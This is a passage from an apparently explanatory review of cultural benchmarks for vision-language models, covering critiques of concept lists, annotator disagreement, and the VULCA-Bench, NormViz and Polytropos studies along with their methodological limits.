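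The strongest form of the argument is that people create culture as they deal with one another, and no list can fully answer it. Zhou and colleagues quote an exchange between two Latina students from rival gangs. One speaks Spanish to the other, who tells her not to because her Spanish isn't good enough. Both remarks strengthen the link between Spanish and being Mexican. A question about which language Mexican Americans speak would not cover any of this.

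### Objects, practices and meanings

Yadav and colleagues take their framework partly from the art historian Erwin Panofsky, who distinguished three levels of understanding an image. A viewer first describes what is visible, then recognises conventional symbols, and finally interprets the image in light of a worldview and a period. Yadav and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a hand with the thumb and forefinger forming a circle. The hand is easy to describe, but it takes cultural knowledge to recognise that the gesture means "perfect" in the United States and is an insult in Turkey or Brazil.

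They argue that current models can usually identify the visible form but rarely the symbolic meaning, though they ran no experiments to test this. But a list can include "What does this gesture mean in Brazil?" as easily as "What is this dish called?" The objection therefore applies to lists that contain only objects, which make up much of the material in the benchmarks described so far.

### One correct answer

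An answer key with one answer per question treats a culture's members as if they agreed. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary accuracy then penalises answers that are valid for some members of the group. It cites a study in which annotators from five English-speaking countries disagreed significantly about what counts as hate speech.

Majority voting hides the disagreement but doesn't settle it. Suppose 30% of a country's people hold a different view of a custom from the other 70%, and the builders ask three people chosen at random. The probability that the vote goes to the larger group is

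0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

On 63% of such questions, the three annotators would split two to one. The published answer key wouldn't show the split, and a model that gave the minority answer would get no credit.

This matters more for some image questions than for others. Few people would dispute whether a cord has two tails, and new annotators nearly always agreed with MaRVL's answer key. What an object means is more open to dispute. In CulturalVQA, coral beads are a sign of Nigerian royalty, but brides in parts of southern Nigeria wear them too, so a Nigerian could reasonably answer "marriage". AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend publishing such disagreements as part of the data.

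Scoring each answer separately against a single answer key can also miss a pattern across answers. Oh and colleagues mention that models asked about West Java kept answering "seblak", a local dish, using it as a stock reply for the whole province.

### Culture outside the cultural items

Oh and colleagues mainly argue that culture affects every evaluation, including those not labelled cultural. They cite a finding that 28% of MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, requires culturally sensitive knowledge. A test of email writing can also favour one culture. In Korea, professional emails to a superior often begin with a remark about the season, which a marker used to English emails might treat as padding.

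The argument applies to general image benchmarks, as the ImageNet classifier's mistakes about Indian bridegrooms showed, but the 28% figure doesn't, because MMLU is a text benchmark. Human ratings of image captions may also depend on the raters' culture. Oh and colleagues cite research in which Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the middle of a scale while Americans readily gave high scores. If Moroccan and Emirati raters differ in a similar way, some of the gap between their caption ratings in JEEM comes from the raters rather than the captions.

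### The case for lists

A model that can't recognise a dish in a photograph can't answer questions about when people eat it or what it means to them unless someone names the dish. De Leon and colleagues likewise treat recognition as necessary but not sufficient in *Tanawpamana*. Models are also still far from reliable at recognising less famous things, as GPT-5.2's results on CulturalBind showed. Nikandrou and colleagues add that missing or inaccurate knowledge can disadvantage users from underrepresented groups. A person who photographs a medicine, a tool or a religious object and gets the wrong name has a practical problem, even if the benchmark that tests for such errors relies on a thin idea of culture.

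Lists also make mistakes easier to find. Anyone can count the entries, notice that the list includes no clothing from a region, or show a disputed picture to someone from the region concerned. Researchers can run the same items on later models and see what has changed. An ethnographer's judgement of a long conversation is much harder to repeat, and doing so for 16 countries would cost a great deal. The critics have yet to show that their proposals would produce reliable scores. Yadav and colleagues explicitly leave that work to others, and Oh and colleagues describe their work as a position paper.

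Communities may also want models to recognise things from their cultures. More than 400 people contributed to SEACrowd, a collection of Southeast Asian data that AlKhamissi and colleagues praise, but participation is only indirect evidence of what a community wants, because contributors are often researchers and may gain a publication. Yadav and colleagues suggest a more direct method, Photovoice, in which members of a community take the pictures and explain them. This could still produce a list, but the community would decide what goes on it.

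Oh and colleagues themselves accept that knowledge of cultural facts is important. The disagreement is mainly about what people can conclude from a high score and which faults a better list could fix.

| Criticism | What it counts against | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Countries are not cultures | Lists that record only a country | Record region and community, and accept several labels |
| Culture changes | Any fixed list | Date the answers and replace some items each year |
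| Objects are not practices or meanings | Lists made up only of objects | Add customs, uses and symbols |
| Members of a group disagree | Keys with a single answer | Publish every annotator's answer |
| Culture shapes all evaluation | Treating a cultural benchmark as a sufficient check | Examine general benchmarks too |

Only the second criticism applies to every list. Builders can address it by replacing items, but if they replace them all, they can't tell whether a higher score means a better model or an easier test, so they have to keep some old items for comparison. Even a list revised every year can't capture what people create in an exchange like the one between the two students.

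### Expert art critiques in five layers

*VULCA-BENCH* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces short answers with essays. It contains 7,410 pairs of an artwork and an expert critique in Chinese and English, and adapts Panofsky's levels into five layers: visible content, technique, symbolism, historical context and philosophy of art. A model might identify the flowers and the ink wash in a Chinese painting of plum blossoms but miss that the blossoms stand for resilience, or that the painting belongs to an old tradition of depicting four particular plants.

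Each of eight traditions has its own checklist of 25 to 30 topics, 225 in all. In a pilot with 336 artworks, five models wrote critiques, and a program searched them for keywords linked to each topic. The score is the share of the checklist that the program found:

topics found / topics on the checklist

The models covered 78% to 89% of the topics in the first two layers, but only 41% to 58% in the other three. The gap was 31 to 40 points for every model, although Yu and colleagues give it as 25 to 40 in their text.

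Some of this gap probably reflects how people write about art, since the experts' own critiques covered at least 93% of the topics in the lower two layers but 70% to 89% in the upper three. Keyword matching is also a weak test of interpretation. Expert reviewers judged only 78% of the matches to be correct, and a model can get credit for using the Chinese term for "spirit resonance" without explaining where it appears in the painting. Yu and colleagues list this use of terms without explanation among the models' errors.

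VULCA-Bench tests whether models understand meanings, which most object lists don't, and it doesn't treat countries as cultures. But its categories are uneven. One of the eight "traditions" is the Hermitage, a museum in St Petersburg, and another is murals. Western and Chinese art make up 82% of the collection, although the pilot used equal numbers from seven traditions. The experts agreed fairly well on which topics a critique covered, but that doesn't show they would interpret a painting the same way. Because the images come from museums, the benchmark leaves out most of everyday life.

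### Social norms in pairs of pictures

Yerukola and colleagues built NormViz to test behaviour instead of objects. It has 3,272 pairs of pictures from 16 countries, based on 1,140 norms. One pair shows two similar plates as gifts in Japan, one with four koi carp and the other with three. The Japanese word for "four" sounds like the word for "death". A model sees each picture separately, with the name of the country, and must label the behaviour culturally significant, offensive or neutral. It gets credit only if it labels both pictures correctly.

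The best of 21 models, Gemini 3 Flash, labeled both pictures correctly in 25.3% of the pairs, and GPT-5.2 did so in 22.7%. Random guessing among three labels would succeed one time in nine (11.1%), so Gemini's score corrected for chance is about 16%. A model that always gives both pictures in a pair the same label scores zero, because the two correct labels always differ.

When the models received a written description in place of the picture, GPT-5.2's score doubled to 45.3%. Yerukola and colleagues conclude that models have trouble seeing the behaviour but more trouble judging it. The labels may make judging harder, because nearly 64% of the pairs contrast "significant" with "neutral", and the line between them isn't obvious. The builders give reaching for food with chopsticks as one example of neutral behaviour, but a model could reasonably call this significant, since it is the proper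 way to use them.

The results of further training fit this explanation. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL 4B on 64,000 generated images of norms that NormViz doesn't test, and its NormViz score rose from 14.9% to 27.7%, so the model can't simply have memorised the answers. Its F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses, rose by 21 points on neutral behaviour, 18 on offensive behaviour and less than one on significant behaviour. The model may have become better at judging norms, or it may have learned how the builders use the word "neutral". Labels from local people who had no part in building the benchmark would help show which.

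NormViz also shows that a benchmark can test practices instead of objects and still have the other problems. It takes its norms from three text benchmarks, and 5,783 of the initial 7,463 came from one of them, NormAd. AlKhamissi and colleagues criticise NormAd for assuming consensus and reducing moral judgement to simple ratings. NormViz then used three annotators per pair and dropped pairs without a majority label, so the most disputed customs are the least likely to appear.

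About 93% of the pairs use generated or edited images. Gemini's F1 score was 58.4 on fully generated pairs and 37.0 on pairs of real photographs, so its overall score may overstate its performance on real scenes.

### Particular objects and typical ones

A concept list consists of types: the agal, kabsa, the nadaswaram. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Polytropos*, a report from November 2026, tested whether models' descriptions preserve anything about the particular object in front of them. They used 374 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Getty. The test has four steps:

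1. A model writes a museum-style description of an object.
2. An image generator draws a picture from the description alone.
3. GPT-4.1-mini names the culture shown in that picture.
4. The researchers compare the result with GPT-4.1-mini's answer for the original photograph.

GPT-4.1-mini named the recorded culture for 52.1% of the photographs and for 54.6% to 59.1% of the pictures redrawn from descriptions, depending on which of five models had written the descriptions. Jiang and colleagues conclude that descriptions make objects look more typical of their culture. The increase was statistically significant for only two of the five models. One of those was GPT-4.1-mini, which may be better at identifying the culture in pictures drawn from its own descriptions. The models also received catalogue information with the photographs, and a description that includes the word "Japanese" will produce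 a recognisably Japanese picture even if the model learned nothing from the object.

This method is a weaker test of the claim that the particular object disappears. GPT-4.1-mini reported recognising the specific object in 0.49% of the redrawn pictures, compared with 2.67% of the photographs. But the researchers could confirm its identification for only three of the 374 photographs, which is too few to show how much the descriptions lost.

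Museum curators' descriptions seem to make objects easier to identify. A language model claimed to identify a specific object from 32.6% of them, compared with 8% to 13% of the models' descriptions of the same objects. But most of the claims based on curators' descriptions failed the check, and only 9.6% of those descriptions led to a confirmed identification. For the models' descriptions of the full set of objects, the confirmed share was 5.4% to 7.8%.

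The individual cases are more convincing. One model description turned the yellow of a Japanese print into "gold", and another attributed the natural pattern of a stone panel to ink. Both errors keep the object recognisably East Asian but change its material or how it was made. Jiang and colleagues discuss only seven such cases, too few to show how common such errors are.

The cultural labels in Polytropos are also a problem. Of the 100 objects from the Americas, 99 are labelled "American", and GPT-4.1-mini recognised only 25 of the photographs as American. It placed one redrawn object in European Rococo, which may be a fair description of the object's style. An American object in a European style belongs to both histories, but if the answer key lists only one, the other is scored as wrong. The human descriptions come from curators, and Jiang and colleagues want future work to include descriptions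 by the communities that made the objects.

### A narrower goal

Zhou and colleagues suggest that much of this research should aim for localisation, which means adapting a product to its users. Developers would first have to state what the system is for and who will use it. For a health chatbot, users' medical knowledge may matter more than their nationality. For a recipe app, it might be useful to know which local ingredient can replace one that the shops don't sell.

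A list built for the recipe app would still consist of foods, but the choice of foods would depend on who uses the app, and the developers could update it when the shops' stock changed. They could also test whether the app suggests a usable substitute, which matters more to a cook than whether it can name the dish in a photograph. The score would apply only to that app and its users, so nobody could use it to rank models by their understanding of a whole culture.
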